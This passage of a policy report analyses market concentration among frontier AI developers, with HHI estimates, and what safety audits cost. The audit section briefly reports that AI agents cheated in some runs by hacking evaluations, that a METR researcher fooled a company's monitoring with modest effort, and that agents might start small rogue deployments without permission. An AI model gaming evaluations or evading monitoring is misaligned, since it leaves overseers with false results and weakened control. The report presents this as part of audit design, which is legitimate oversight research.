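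Customers still benefit in this example, because quality roughly triples between those two market sizes while the price rises by about 10%. Ford and Stern conclude that consumers can gain when competition on quality raises concentration. An auditor would not benefit from those gains and would have fewer companies to work for.

### Does frontier training fit the theory?

Frontier developers can predict fairly well how much quality their spending will buy. Korinek and Vipra note that scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and model performance, make large investments less risky. Over 15 years, leading developers increased their training compute by a factor of 4.1 a year and their spending on it by a factor of about 3.1. They also responded to each other. OpenAI, for example, released seven updates to GPT-4 in under 20 months, several of them shortly after another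 company's model took first place in the rankings.

The number of leading developers has also stayed about the same while the market has grown. Korinek and Vipra listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic as the top four in late 2024. Goldstein and Salib (2026) name the same companies, with a "maybe" for xAI. Anthropic alone is on course for about $50 billion of revenue in 2026, roughly 17 times the estimate for the entire market in 2023. If F had stayed the same, a 17-fold increase in spending would have supported about four times as many developers.

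That comparison covers only a few years and relies on market estimates that may differ in scope. Scarce chips could also have limited the number of leaders, regardless of how much developers chose to spend. But Sutton's theory predicts this pattern, which is hard to explain if F is fixed.

It is less clear that customers follow quality closely enough to reward the developer with the best model. By late 2024 several companies had caught up with OpenAI's models, but Korinek and Vipra found that OpenAI still had a significant lead in users and revenue because it had been first. If customers stay with a developer out of habit, a developer gains less from having the best model and has less reason to outspend its rivals.

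The value of γ is also unknown. Goldstein and Salib say that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. If that means a thousandfold increase, γ is about 10 and the market has room for almost seven leaders. But Sutton's "quality" is what customers will pay for, which may rise much faster than test scores. A model that goes from doing 90% of tasks correctly to 99% scores only 10% higher on a test, but it makes one-tenth as many errors. A company that no longer has to check every answer might pay several times as much for the better model. γ would then be much lower, and the market might have room for only three or four leaders.

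In a later version of the theory, which Sheldon also describes, concentration depends on how far the same research improves products for different kinds of customer. When it improves many of them, a big spender can take business from specialists everywhere, and the market becomes concentrated. An industry can spend heavily and still have many firms if each kind of customer needs separate research. Frontier AI looks closer to the first case, since the same model can write code, edit text and plan a holiday. A developer that concentrates on programming tools would still face rivals whose general training makes their models better at programming. Specialists would have a better chance if reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, turned out to need separate and costly practice environments for each occupation.

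A high research budget doesn't by itself prove that a market will be concentrated. Sheldon reports that US biotechnology companies spent 71.4% of their sales on research and development between 1996 and 2000, compared with 10.5% for drugs and medicines. From 1998, six companies accounted for over 80% of US trials of genetically modified crops, and Sheldon considers Sutton's theory a plausible explanation. But most studies across industries find only a weak link between research spending and concentration after controlling for differences between industries. That is to be expected if the theory predicts only a minimum level of concentration.

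### The dispute over natural monopoly

Korinek and Vipra base their concern about concentration on economies of scale and economies of scope. Economies of scope exist when one company can make several products more cheaply than separate companies could. Adapting a model to a new use costs much less than pre-training it, so a general developer can spread the pre-training cost across every industry, while a developer that serves only hospitals has to recover all of it from hospitals.

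In September 2023, *Market concentration implications of foundation models* found a tendency towards natural monopoly among the most capable models. An April 2024 draft of the same paper was more cautious, describing only a tendency towards concentration. By November the claim was only that economies of scale and scope "may" create such a tendency in the future. xAI, which reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, was cited as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. In Sutton's theory, a market can be open to such entrants and still have few leaders, because entrants must match whatever the existing leaders have chosen to spend.

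INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of the 2024 paper, adds a reason why the leaders could later widen their lead. A company with a more capable AI system could use it to speed up work on the next one, and so get better systems for the same money. The entry model leaves out this advantage because it assumes that every developer gets the same return on its research.

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman make the stronger claim that AI may already have the structure of a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib describe this argument as based partly on economies of scale and partly on data. Popular products collect more data from their users, which improves the next model and attracts more users. Narechania and Sitaraman want the government to consider regulating prices, funding competitors or building a public alternative before the market consolidates.

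Narechania also conceded in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that the fixed costs of developing software were not all that high in absolute terms, and could seem trivial next to those of a power plant and an electric grid. Competition in software therefore wasted less money than competition between utilities. That comparison no longer holds when each leading developer spends $20 billion a year. Every additional leader would repeat spending equal to 13% of a $150 billion market, although some of the money would fund different research and might produce something new.

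Goldstein and Salib reply that the fixed cost means little until it is compared with demand. They estimate that training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion and serving ChatGPT's users cost around $5 billion, against revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. In their view, fixed costs on this scale do not exclude competitors. They add that the cost of training a model to a given capability halves about every eight months, and that user data matters much less now that developers rely on reinforcement learning.

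The entry model supports their choice of ratio, since S/F determines N. But their figure for F is too low because it covers only a training run. Subtracting $5 billion in serving costs from OpenAI's revenue leaves $8 billion. That would pay for eight such runs, but it is less than the $9 billion the company expected to spend on research compute that year. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier companies lose money and attribute this mainly to investment in research and growth. But a developer has to keep paying for research to remain at the frontier, so research spending belongs in F.

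Falling training costs also help competition less than Goldstein and Salib suggest. They imagine a 19th-century railway industry in which the cost of laying track halved every eight months, so that a second company could soon build the same line cheaply. The analogy fits developers trying to match an existing model, but leading developers can spend the savings on training a better one. In Sutton's model, the price of research has no effect on the number of firms in a very large market, because firms respond to cheaper research by doing more of it.

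Korinek and Vipra report that Gans (2024), in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes the data used to train a model, which mainly affects who can enter the market, from the input data it receives during use, which affects the cost and quality of products already on sale. The cost of buying training data therefore belongs in F. An advantage in input data would instead give some developers better products or lower serving costs, which the assumption that all developers are equal would hide.

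*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a RAND report from the same year, addresses the question directly. Goldstein and Salib count it among the analyses that predate reasoning models and DeepSeek's cheap V3 model. Any 2024 estimate of S/F also needs recalculating, because customer spending and research budgets have both grown so much since then.

### What the 2026 accounts support

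Anthropic's accounts support the premise that serving customers costs little compared with what they pay. In the first half of 2026, its cost of revenue was about 15% of revenue, down from 88% a year earlier. These figures are consistent with strong economies of scale, although they depend on how the company divides the cost of shared chips between serving customers and research. They also mean that Anthropic no longer prices close to cost, the pattern Korinek and Vipra saw in 2024.

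A margin that high doesn't fit the simple quantity model either. Anthropic keeps about 62% of its revenue even after counting free access, sales, marketing and payments to partners as costs of serving customers, whereas three equal developers selling the same product would keep 33% in the model. The difference could arise because customers prefer Claude, or because a compute shortage kept rivals from selling more. If margins stayed at 62% however many companies entered, a $150 billion market could support 4.7 developers with fixed costs of $20 billion each. If the margins came from a temporary shortage, they will shrink as new data centres open, and so will the number of developers the market can support.

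The premise that fixed costs are small relative to revenue fits these figures poorly. If the fourth quarter matches the third, Anthropic's 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion, and a fixed cost of $20 billion would be 40% of that. This share gives another way to estimate N, without a figure for the whole market. In the quantity model, each developer's fixed cost is 1/N of its revenue when entry stops. A share of 40% therefore corresponds to 2.5 developers, and the $12 billion floor, at 24%, to about four. Both results assume that Anthropic is a typical leader and is roughly breaking even. The break-even assumption is reasonable for now, since Anthropic's operating loss was about 4% of revenue in the first half.

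The evidence on whether fixed costs grow with the market is mixed. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal compute rose nearly fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but its revenue rose 14-fold, so the share of revenue going to this compute fell from 103% to 36%. On its own, that fall would leave room for more developers, but some of it was inevitable because Anthropic had been spending more than its entire revenue to build for customers it didn't have yet, and the share would drop as they arrived. In the third quarter the share was between 19% and 38%, depending on how Anthropic used the compute it rented at short notice, so it is unclear whether the fall continued.

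The next few years of accounts should make this clearer, especially if OpenAI publishes comparable figures. Under Sutton's theory, research spending would level off as a share of revenue while the market kept growing, and the number of leaders would stay about the same. If that share kept falling but margins did not, each leader would make growing profits, and a company with $20 billion to spend would have a good reason to enter.

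## Measuring concentration when cheaper followers are counted

The entry model estimates how many leading developers a market can support, but customers can also buy from followers, which spend much less. Whether the market for AI models is concentrated depends partly on whether it includes those followers.

### Choosing which models to count

Goldstein and Salib argue that the market extends well beyond the three or four developers at the frontier. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, are about six months behind, and many of their models are free.

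The April 2024 draft of *Market concentration implications of foundation models* distinguished a concentrated frontier of two developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, from a competitive market of followers. The two leaders' models scored about 90 on a test of knowledge across 57 subjects, while the model from Anthropic, one of the followers, scored 78.5. A list of frontier developers can go out of date within a year or two.

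Competition authorities often define a market by imagining a price rise. Suppose one company owned every frontier model and raised all their prices by 5%. If enough customers switched to followers to make the rise unprofitable, the followers belong in the same market. A company that earns a margin of m dollars on every $100 of sales can afford to lose this fraction of them:

5 ÷ (m + 5)

At Anthropic's margin of about 62%, a 5% price rise stops being profitable if it loses more than 7.5% of sales. Such a low threshold seems to support defining the market widely, but high margins are also a sign that customers don't leave easily. The test can also make the market look wider than it is if prices are already well above the competitive level, because customers may then be considering substitutes they would otherwise have ignored.

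The answer probably also differs by task. A company that sorts customer emails may be happy with a follower's model, while one that leaves an AI agent to work on its software for hours may want the best available. (An agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.) A regulator worried about dangerous capabilities would choose a boundary for a different reason and include any model with those capabilities, whoever buys it.

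### Calculating the index

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 10,000. Four frontier developers with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% score 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, in this case 3.3.

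If six followers each have 5% of a wider market and the four leaders share the other 70% in the same proportions as before, the leaders' shares fall to 28%, 21%, 14% and 7%. Those shares contribute 1,470 points and the followers add 25 points each, for a total of 1,620, equivalent to about six equal firms.

Those two results fall on either side of the HHI threshold in the US merger guidelines. The authorities presume a merger is unlawful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market, according to JD Supra's *What You Need to Know*. These guidelines, issued in 2023, lowered the HHI threshold from 2,500. The Trump administration kept them in February 2025, according to JD Supra's *Here to Stay?*, and Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), which reviews the third quarter of that year, still treats them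 as current.

With these shares, the HHI is well above the 1,800 threshold in the frontier market and below it in the wider market. In this example, followers need about a quarter of the market to bring the index under the threshold. When two firms merge, the HHI rises by twice the product of their shares. A merger of the two smallest leaders would therefore add 196 points in the wider market and bring the index to 1,816, back above the threshold.

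The threshold applies only to mergers, so a company that reaches a high share by making a better product doesn't break the guidelines. An HHI of 3,000 also doesn't prove that customers pay too much. *The Structural Presumption* (Wohlleben, 2025) finds that the change in HHI alone may predict whether a merged firm will raise its own prices better than the 2023 thresholds do.

### Why followers might keep the market open

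Goldstein and Salib expect followers to stay close behind because training costs halve about every eight months and extra compute brings diminishing returns. If a model's errors are inversely proportional to its training compute raised to the power of 0.05, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would make only 12% more errors, and one with a hundredth would make 26% more.

They also point to falling prices. OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of input for its o3 model and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5, released in August 2025. Tokens are the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. But some frontier prices rose in 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cost significantly more than its predecessor and that OpenAI raised prices by up to 92% with GPT-5.5. Anthropic later cut prices on some new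 versions. If followers are holding leaders' prices down, they are not doing so consistently.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers

The best-known evidence that followers can train models cheaply is DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts its training cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training used 2.664 million of those hours, on 2,048 chips for a little under two months. DeepSeek spent another 119,000 hours extending the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 on post-training.

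The chip-hours are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted about 2.5 million hours by applying standard formulas to V3's size and training data. V3 was also unusually efficient. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta used 30.84 million hours on better chips to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed no better than V3.

But building DeepSeek-V3 from scratch would cost more than the $5.576 million training run. DeepSeek-AI states that this figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change one part of a design to see how much it matters. It also excludes salaries. The post-training stage drew on the reasoning of R1, another DeepSeek model, whose development is not in the total. A newcomer that had to buy 2,048 chips at $40,000 each, including servers and networking, would need about $82 million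 before it could start.

Goldstein and Salib contrast DeepSeek's "just over $5M" with the more than $100 million that OpenAI reported for GPT-4. They accept that DeepSeek's figure excludes research, but reply that OpenAI had research costs too, which could be added to its own figure. They also argue that now that DeepSeek has done the research, anyone can build a model as good as V3 for around $5 million.

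The first part of that reply is reasonable, but the two published figures may not cover the same costs. A fairer comparison uses rental prices for both final training runs. GPT-4's run would have cost about $80 million, roughly 14 times as much as V3's. V3 came out 21 months later, and a cost that halves every eight months would have fallen only about sixfold in that time.

The second part is true but matters little commercially, because V3 is free to download and nobody needs to pay $5 million for a copy. A follower that wants customers has to keep doing research as the frontier advances, which costs much more than DeepSeek's headline figure suggested but far less than leading. In about a year, MiniMax and Z.ai spent 25 and 39 times DeepSeek's figure on research compute, but each spent less than 2% of the $12 billion a year that a leader needs at a minimum.

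Money may not be the main obstacle for Chinese followers. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive: "Money has never been the problem for us." He said the problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips. Estimates of fixed costs don't include this barrier, which can keep a follower from buying chips it can afford.

### How closely followers can follow

DeepSeek's own tests roughly match the six-month lag that Goldstein and Salib give. V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier. But the gap varied by subject, so a single lag in months is a poor guide to the gap on any particular task. On one mathematics test, V3 beat o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model that was only three months old. It was slightly behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on software engineering, and weaker than both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on factual questions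 in English.

Followers also rely on others' published work. V3 is a Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and its method of sending each token to a few specialised parts of the network also builds on published work. Leaders could slow followers down by publishing less.

Followers can also catch up through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. DeepSeek-AI describes distilling its own model, R1. A follower could do the same with a leader's model, unless the leader detected and blocked it. A company that depends on distilling rivals' models can stay close to the frontier but will struggle to overtake those rivals. It may still hold down the price of last year's capabilities.

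However, V3's developers did more than imitate. They introduced a new way to balance work across the specialised parts of the model. They also say they were the first to show that training in a less precise number format, which saves memory and time, works at very large scale. They published both methods, so leaders can use them too.

### What customers paid for in 2026

Sales are better evidence than benchmarks of whether customers treat followers as substitutes. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates how businesses divide their spending on APIs, the interfaces their software uses to send requests to a model. Anthropic received 55%, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Open-weight models accounted for 19% of usage but only 4% of spending.

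Open-weight models account for a smaller share of spending than of tokens because they are cheaper. They cost $0.13 per million tokens on average, compared with about $0.70 for closed models, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). At those prices, 19% of the tokens would account for 4.2% of the spending, so the token and spending estimates are consistent with each other. Businesses sent about four-fifths of their tokens to models that cost more than five times as much, which supports the view that many customers will pay far more for a model that is a few months ahead.

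Followers' share of usage nevertheless rose from 11% to 19% in a year, while the average price of their tokens fell by about two-thirds. Their share of spending reportedly fell from 6% to 4% over the same period, although Menlo Ventures writes that it "remains" 4%. Spending among the followers is concentrated too. Chinese developers took 89% of what US businesses spent on open-weight models, and Moonshot AI's Kimi models alone took 61%.

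Customers have reasons besides quality to avoid open-weight models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers at large companies and found that only 46% of OpenAI's customers used its latest models. Many stayed with older ones that worked well enough, so a small gap in capability can't explain why they don't switch to a free open-weight model. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that the officers who preferred closed models cited data security and a shortage of in-house AI staff, as well as faster improvement.

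These surveys allow several estimates of the HHI. The ranges allow for not knowing how the smallest shares divide among companies.

| What is measured | Largest shares | HHI | Source of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| API spending in 2026, three leaders only | 58%, 33%, 9% | 4,510 | Menlo Ventures |
| API spending in 2026, with followers | 55%, 31%, 9% | 4,070–4,090 | Menlo Ventures |
| API spending in 2025, with followers | 40%, 27%, 21% | 2,770–2,910 | Menlo Ventures |
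| Tokens used in 2026, with followers | 46%, 26%, 12% | about 3,000 | Estimate from Menlo's figures |
| Model spending expected in 2026 | 53%, 18%, 18% | 3,460–3,580 | The Decoder |

The token estimate assumes that each company's share of closed-model usage equals its share of closed-model spending, and likewise for open-weight models. The estimate is rough because Google's tokens may cost less than Anthropic's. It also treats Moonshot AI as the seller of every Kimi token, although any company with enough chips can host an open-weight model and compete on price. Counting the hosts as separate sellers would lower the estimate by up to 150 points.

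Counting followers lowers the 2026 spending index by only about 10%, because they earn so little. Even the token estimate is far above 1,800. The index for API spending also rose by more than 1,100 points in a year without a merger between any of the leaders. It is just over 4,000, which is equivalent to a market of about 2.5 equal-sized firms.

Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, and a16z, an investor in OpenAI, each found that the company it had invested in was in the lead. In the a16z survey, published in January 2026, OpenAI had about 56% of spending. The two firms asked different companies about different kinds of spending several months apart, so both could be right. The market is highly concentrated whichever company is first.

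Both surveys probably undercount followers. Menlo surveyed almost 400 decision-makers at US companies, which may be less likely than Chinese companies to use Chinese models. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers pays no API bill, so its use wouldn't appear in API spending. But to bring the HHI down to 1,800, this missing use would have to be worth about half of all recorded API spending, even if spread across many small developers.

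Adoption figures are not market shares, and calculating the HHI from them is a common error. Ramp, a company that handles business payments, found that 34.4% of its customers paid Anthropic in April 2026 and 32.3% paid OpenAI, but a customer can pay both developers and may spend much more with one of them. The Decoder reports that 81% of the companies in the a16z survey used three or more families of models. That makes it easier for them to move work between suppliers, which the HHI doesn't measure.

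### When investors are also suppliers, resellers and rivals

An HHI also depends on which companies count as separate. According to *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, OpenAI received 39% of spending on generative AI in 2023, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%, which gives an HHI of at least 2,470. But Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models. If Microsoft's sales count as OpenAI's, OpenAI's share is 69% and the HHI almost doubles, to at least 4,810.

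Anthropic's ties are even more complicated. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion in the company and may add up to $15 billion, while Google has invested about $23 billion and committed another $20 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic computing power, resell Claude to their cloud customers and offer their own AI models.

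In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through the three companies' cloud marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. Customers pay the cloud company, which takes a fee before passing the money on. Anthropic warned investors that these companies can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models. Market shares don't measure the influence these rivals have over Anthropic because they handle nearly half of its sales.

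Economists sometimes adjust the HHI for partial ownership. If Google had a 10% stake in Anthropic and no say in how it was run, the adjustment would be

0.10 × 55 × 9 ≈ 50 points

With a 10% stake in Anthropic, Google would get back 10 cents of every dollar of profit Anthropic made from customers Google had lost, so it would have slightly less reason to compete for them. A full merger would add 2 × 55 × 9 = 990 points. The 10% is only an example, and the adjustment doesn't cover influence from supplying chips or reselling Claude.

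These ties may also have made the market less concentrated. Anthropic might never have afforded frontier training without money and chips from larger companies. Goldstein and Salib note that the big technology companies don't own or control OpenAI or Anthropic outright, and that Microsoft and OpenAI clash as often as they cooperate. The US Federal Trade Commission was concerned enough to open an inquiry in January 2024 into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

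An analyst can deal with this by reporting the HHI twice, once counting every developer separately and once combining linked companies. For API spending in 2026, combining Google and Anthropic raises the index from about 4,080 to 5,070. The true level of competition is probably between the levels these two figures indicate.

### Few leaders or a fixed leader

A market can have few leaders even if the company in first place changes. The HHI doesn't reflect such a change when two companies simply swap shares, because its value stays the same.

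Goldstein and Salib write that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI each had a plausible claim to the world's best model at some point within two to three years. Sales shifted more slowly. According to Menlo Ventures (2025), OpenAI had 50% of the enterprise market at the end of 2023, and by mid-2025 it had 25% of usage while Anthropic had 32%. Among Ramp's customers, Anthropic didn't overtake OpenAI until April 2026.

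The total gain of the companies whose shares rose measures how much of the market moved. Between 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's share of API spending rose 15 points and OpenAI's rose 4, so 19% of the market shifted between developers. Google lost 12 points and smaller developers lost 7. The ranking of the top three didn't change that year, but Google's loss suggests that even a very rich company can't count on keeping its customers. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, writes in The Decoder that in this industry "newcomers can disrupt market leaders in a matter of months".

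For Goldstein and Salib, this combination may be close to ideal. Leaders earn enough from a temporary advantage to pay for the next advance, and followers soon take those profits away, which pushes leaders to innovate again. This argument depends on followers taking the profits, but in 2026 followers took a growing share of the work and hardly any of the money.

A change of leader matters less to an auditor than to a customer. If the same three or four companies take turns in first place, the auditor gains no potential clients. Followers help auditors more, because anyone can examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission. But companies with 4% of the spending between them can't replace the leaders as a source of audit fees.

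## Setting the scope of an audit and estimating its cost

An audit of a frontier developer costs from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million, depending mainly on its scope. The leading developers can easily afford this. But auditors also have fixed costs, and when there are few developers, each developer has to cover a larger share of those costs.

### Choosing the scope

The narrowest audit is a single test of one model, for example to see whether it can help someone work with dangerous viruses. A full set of dangerous-capability evaluations covers several subjects, including hacking, biology and manipulation. The widest audit assesses the whole company, including the models it uses only internally, its computing hardware, its security and how it decides what to release.

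Brundage and colleagues prefer the widest scope, because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the company. The developer may have a riskier model that the auditor never saw, or it may loosen a filter after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm as part of an agent. A company can also protect its public product well but guard the model's parameters poorly, so that a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

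METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, and asked the companies how they used and monitored their agents. One researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to disable or fool its monitoring software, and succeeded with modest effort.

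METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. That conclusion depends partly on each company's monitoring, so a test of a released model could not have supported it. METR now considers periodic company reviews much more promising for this kind of risk than assessments of a single model at release.

A narrow test is the better choice for a narrow claim. If a developer says only that its new model can't write working attack code, testing the model is cheaper than auditing the company, but the result can't support a claim that the company is safe.

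### What each assurance level covers

Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much confidence the conclusions deserve. They describe their cost estimates as loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | What auditors do | What they can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Test several versions of one system, read some internal documents, interview key staff | Deliberate concealment, undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
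| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Repeat some of the company's own tests, examine logs and release decisions, interview staff across departments | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Monitor continuously, with full access to models and authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
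| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Verify hardware and tamper-evident logs, make unannounced inspections, use several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

A full set of dangerous-capability evaluations is close to AAL-1, where the auditor trusts most of what the company says. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but still assumes that the areas it samples are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving it. AAL-4 is based partly on how arms control treaties are verified, and might one day support a safety agreement between the United States and China.

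Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. They said AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

Recent staffing arrangements allow a rough check on these costs. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, is placing a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, or two person-years of work. Jobera's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) reproduces an advertisement for a research post at METR that offers $285,548 to $503,116 a year. If Apollo's staff earn similar amounts, their pay alone comes to about $0.6 million to $1 million.

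Apollo's assessment is narrower than an AAL-2 audit because it covers only whether models might covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. An audit that also covered misuse and model theft would probably cost several million dollars.

The estimates for the two highest levels also look low. At METR's rates, $5 million a year pays for 10 to 17 researchers and leaves nothing for compute. That is a small team for continuous oversight of a company with thousands of employees, and AAL-4 requires several such teams.

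### A formula for the cost

Auditors build some tests once and use them on many developers, while other work has to be done again for each one. The cost of auditing one developer is

B/N + (T × R × p) + H

B is the cost of building the tests, and N is the number of developers tested with them. T is the number of tasks, R is the number of times the model attempts each task, and p is the price of one attempt. H is the cost of staff and human comparison work, such as having experts judge the model's answers.

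In an example with hypothetical inputs, an auditor spends $6 million building 200 tasks, runs each one five times at $50 a run, and spends $500,000 per developer on staff and human comparison.

| | Four developers | Twenty developers |
|---|---|---|
| Building the tests, per developer | $1.5 million | $0.3 million |
| Running the tests | $0.05 million | $0.05 million |
| Staff and human comparison | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
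| Total per developer | $2.05 million | $0.85 million |
| Total for all developers | $8.2 million | $17 million |

Each audit costs about 2.4 times as much when there are four developers as when there are twenty, but auditing all four costs less than half as much as auditing all twenty. Concentration therefore raises the cost for a developer that pays for its own audit and lowers the total for a government or foundation that pays for every audit.

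Competition between auditors also raises costs. If two auditors each build a $6 million set of tests and each audit two of the four developers, the cost of building tests rises to $3 million per developer. Brundage and colleagues want a large and varied pool of auditors, so that the system doesn't depend on one organisation's methods. Sharing tests would make such a pool cheaper.

Shared tests already have some funding. In October 2024 The Audacious Project, a group of donors, committed about $38 million to METR and the research organisation RAND. RAND (2024) said the two would develop tools that all frontier developers could use, and would share them with other researchers, which would make it easier for new organisations to start. If the whole sum went on building tests, it would come to $9.5 million per developer for four developers, or $1.9 million for twenty. These figures are upper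 limits because the money also pays for evaluating each new generation of models.

Auditors can't share all their tests, because a developer could train its model on published questions, which would raise the model's score without making it safer. Each auditor therefore needs some private tests and has to pay for them itself.

Tests also need repairs and replacements. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems in its FrontierMath benchmark in June 2026 and removed another 12. In September it launched a harder set of 68 unsolved mathematics problems, and by 29 October people or AI systems had solved 17 of them (Epoch AI, 2026). If tests that cost $6 million to build are useful for one year instead of three, the annual cost of building them rises from $2 million to $6 million.

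### What the tests cost to run

The 68 problems, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, form a benchmark called FrontierMath Erdős. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the full run for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $20,000 and that the model solved two problems. The other four models that Epoch AI tested solved none.

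Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts with larger budgets. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 in compute, and the model solved five problems. The solutions to the three additional problems cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so the original $300 limit would have stopped all three. In a test of hacking ability, a limit like that could hide a skill that a criminal with $1,000 could use.

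Repeated attempts matter too. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the three additional problems in only one of three tries. If a model succeeds with probability q on each independent attempt, the number of attempts that gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one success is

R = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

rounded up to a whole number. A success rate of one in three requires 8 attempts, and a rate of one in ten requires 29. At $300 an attempt, 68 problems would then cost about $163,000 or $592,000. An auditor who wants to rule out rare successes can therefore spend more on running tests than on staff.

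According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. METR's own spending therefore understates what its evaluations cost. A funder budgeting for a new auditor should include compute at its market price, since developers may not give that auditor the same help.

### Human comparison work

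Checking the mathematics answers was cheap because the models wrote them in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can verify. Most other work needs a human judge. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study by Peter Kirgis and colleagues in which AI agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and the original researchers judged whether the results were good enough to publish.

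An auditor may also have to check how a model got its answer. METR found that agents had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, for example by hacking the evaluation. An auditor who counted only final answers would have overestimated those agents' abilities and missed the cheating.

METR's best-known measurement also depends on human work. It estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, so METR needs human completion times for its tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If a programmer costs $100 an hour, timing one person costs about $7 for a 4-minute task and $1,200 for a 12-hour task.

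The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR couldn't put a firm upper limit on its ability. If a safety policy required extra safeguards for models that could complete 24-hour tasks, this result would not settle whether Claude Opus 4.6 needed them.

Harder tasks would narrow the range, but they take people longer. Timing three people on each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours would require 3,600 hours of work and cost $360,000 at the same hourly rate. With 200-hour tasks, it would require 18,000 hours and cost $1.8 million. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports METR's finding that the length of tasks AI systems could complete doubled about every seven months over six years. At that pace, the human time needed for the same number of tasks at the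 limit of AI ability more than triples each year.

Human timings belong in B because an auditor can use the same ones for every developer, while judging a particular model's work belongs in H. Including the full $360,000 for timings in each of four audits would overstate their total cost by more than $1 million.

The formula leaves out some costs. The developer's staff spend time answering questions and preparing documents. Auditors also need to protect the secrets they see. METR's *Updates* mention two security incidents at METR in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors may turn down work on the riskiest systems if their possible liability is too large compared with their fees.

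### What auditors can spend

METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), it asked for about $5 million for each of its three main areas of work in 2026. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to CNBC (2026). Commitments may cover several years, so this amount isn't directly comparable with the 2024 contributions, but the increase is large.

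Commercial evaluators are growing too. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models perform industry-specific tasks, went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. But that growth won't necessarily add much capacity for safety audits, since such tests don't show whether a model is dangerous.

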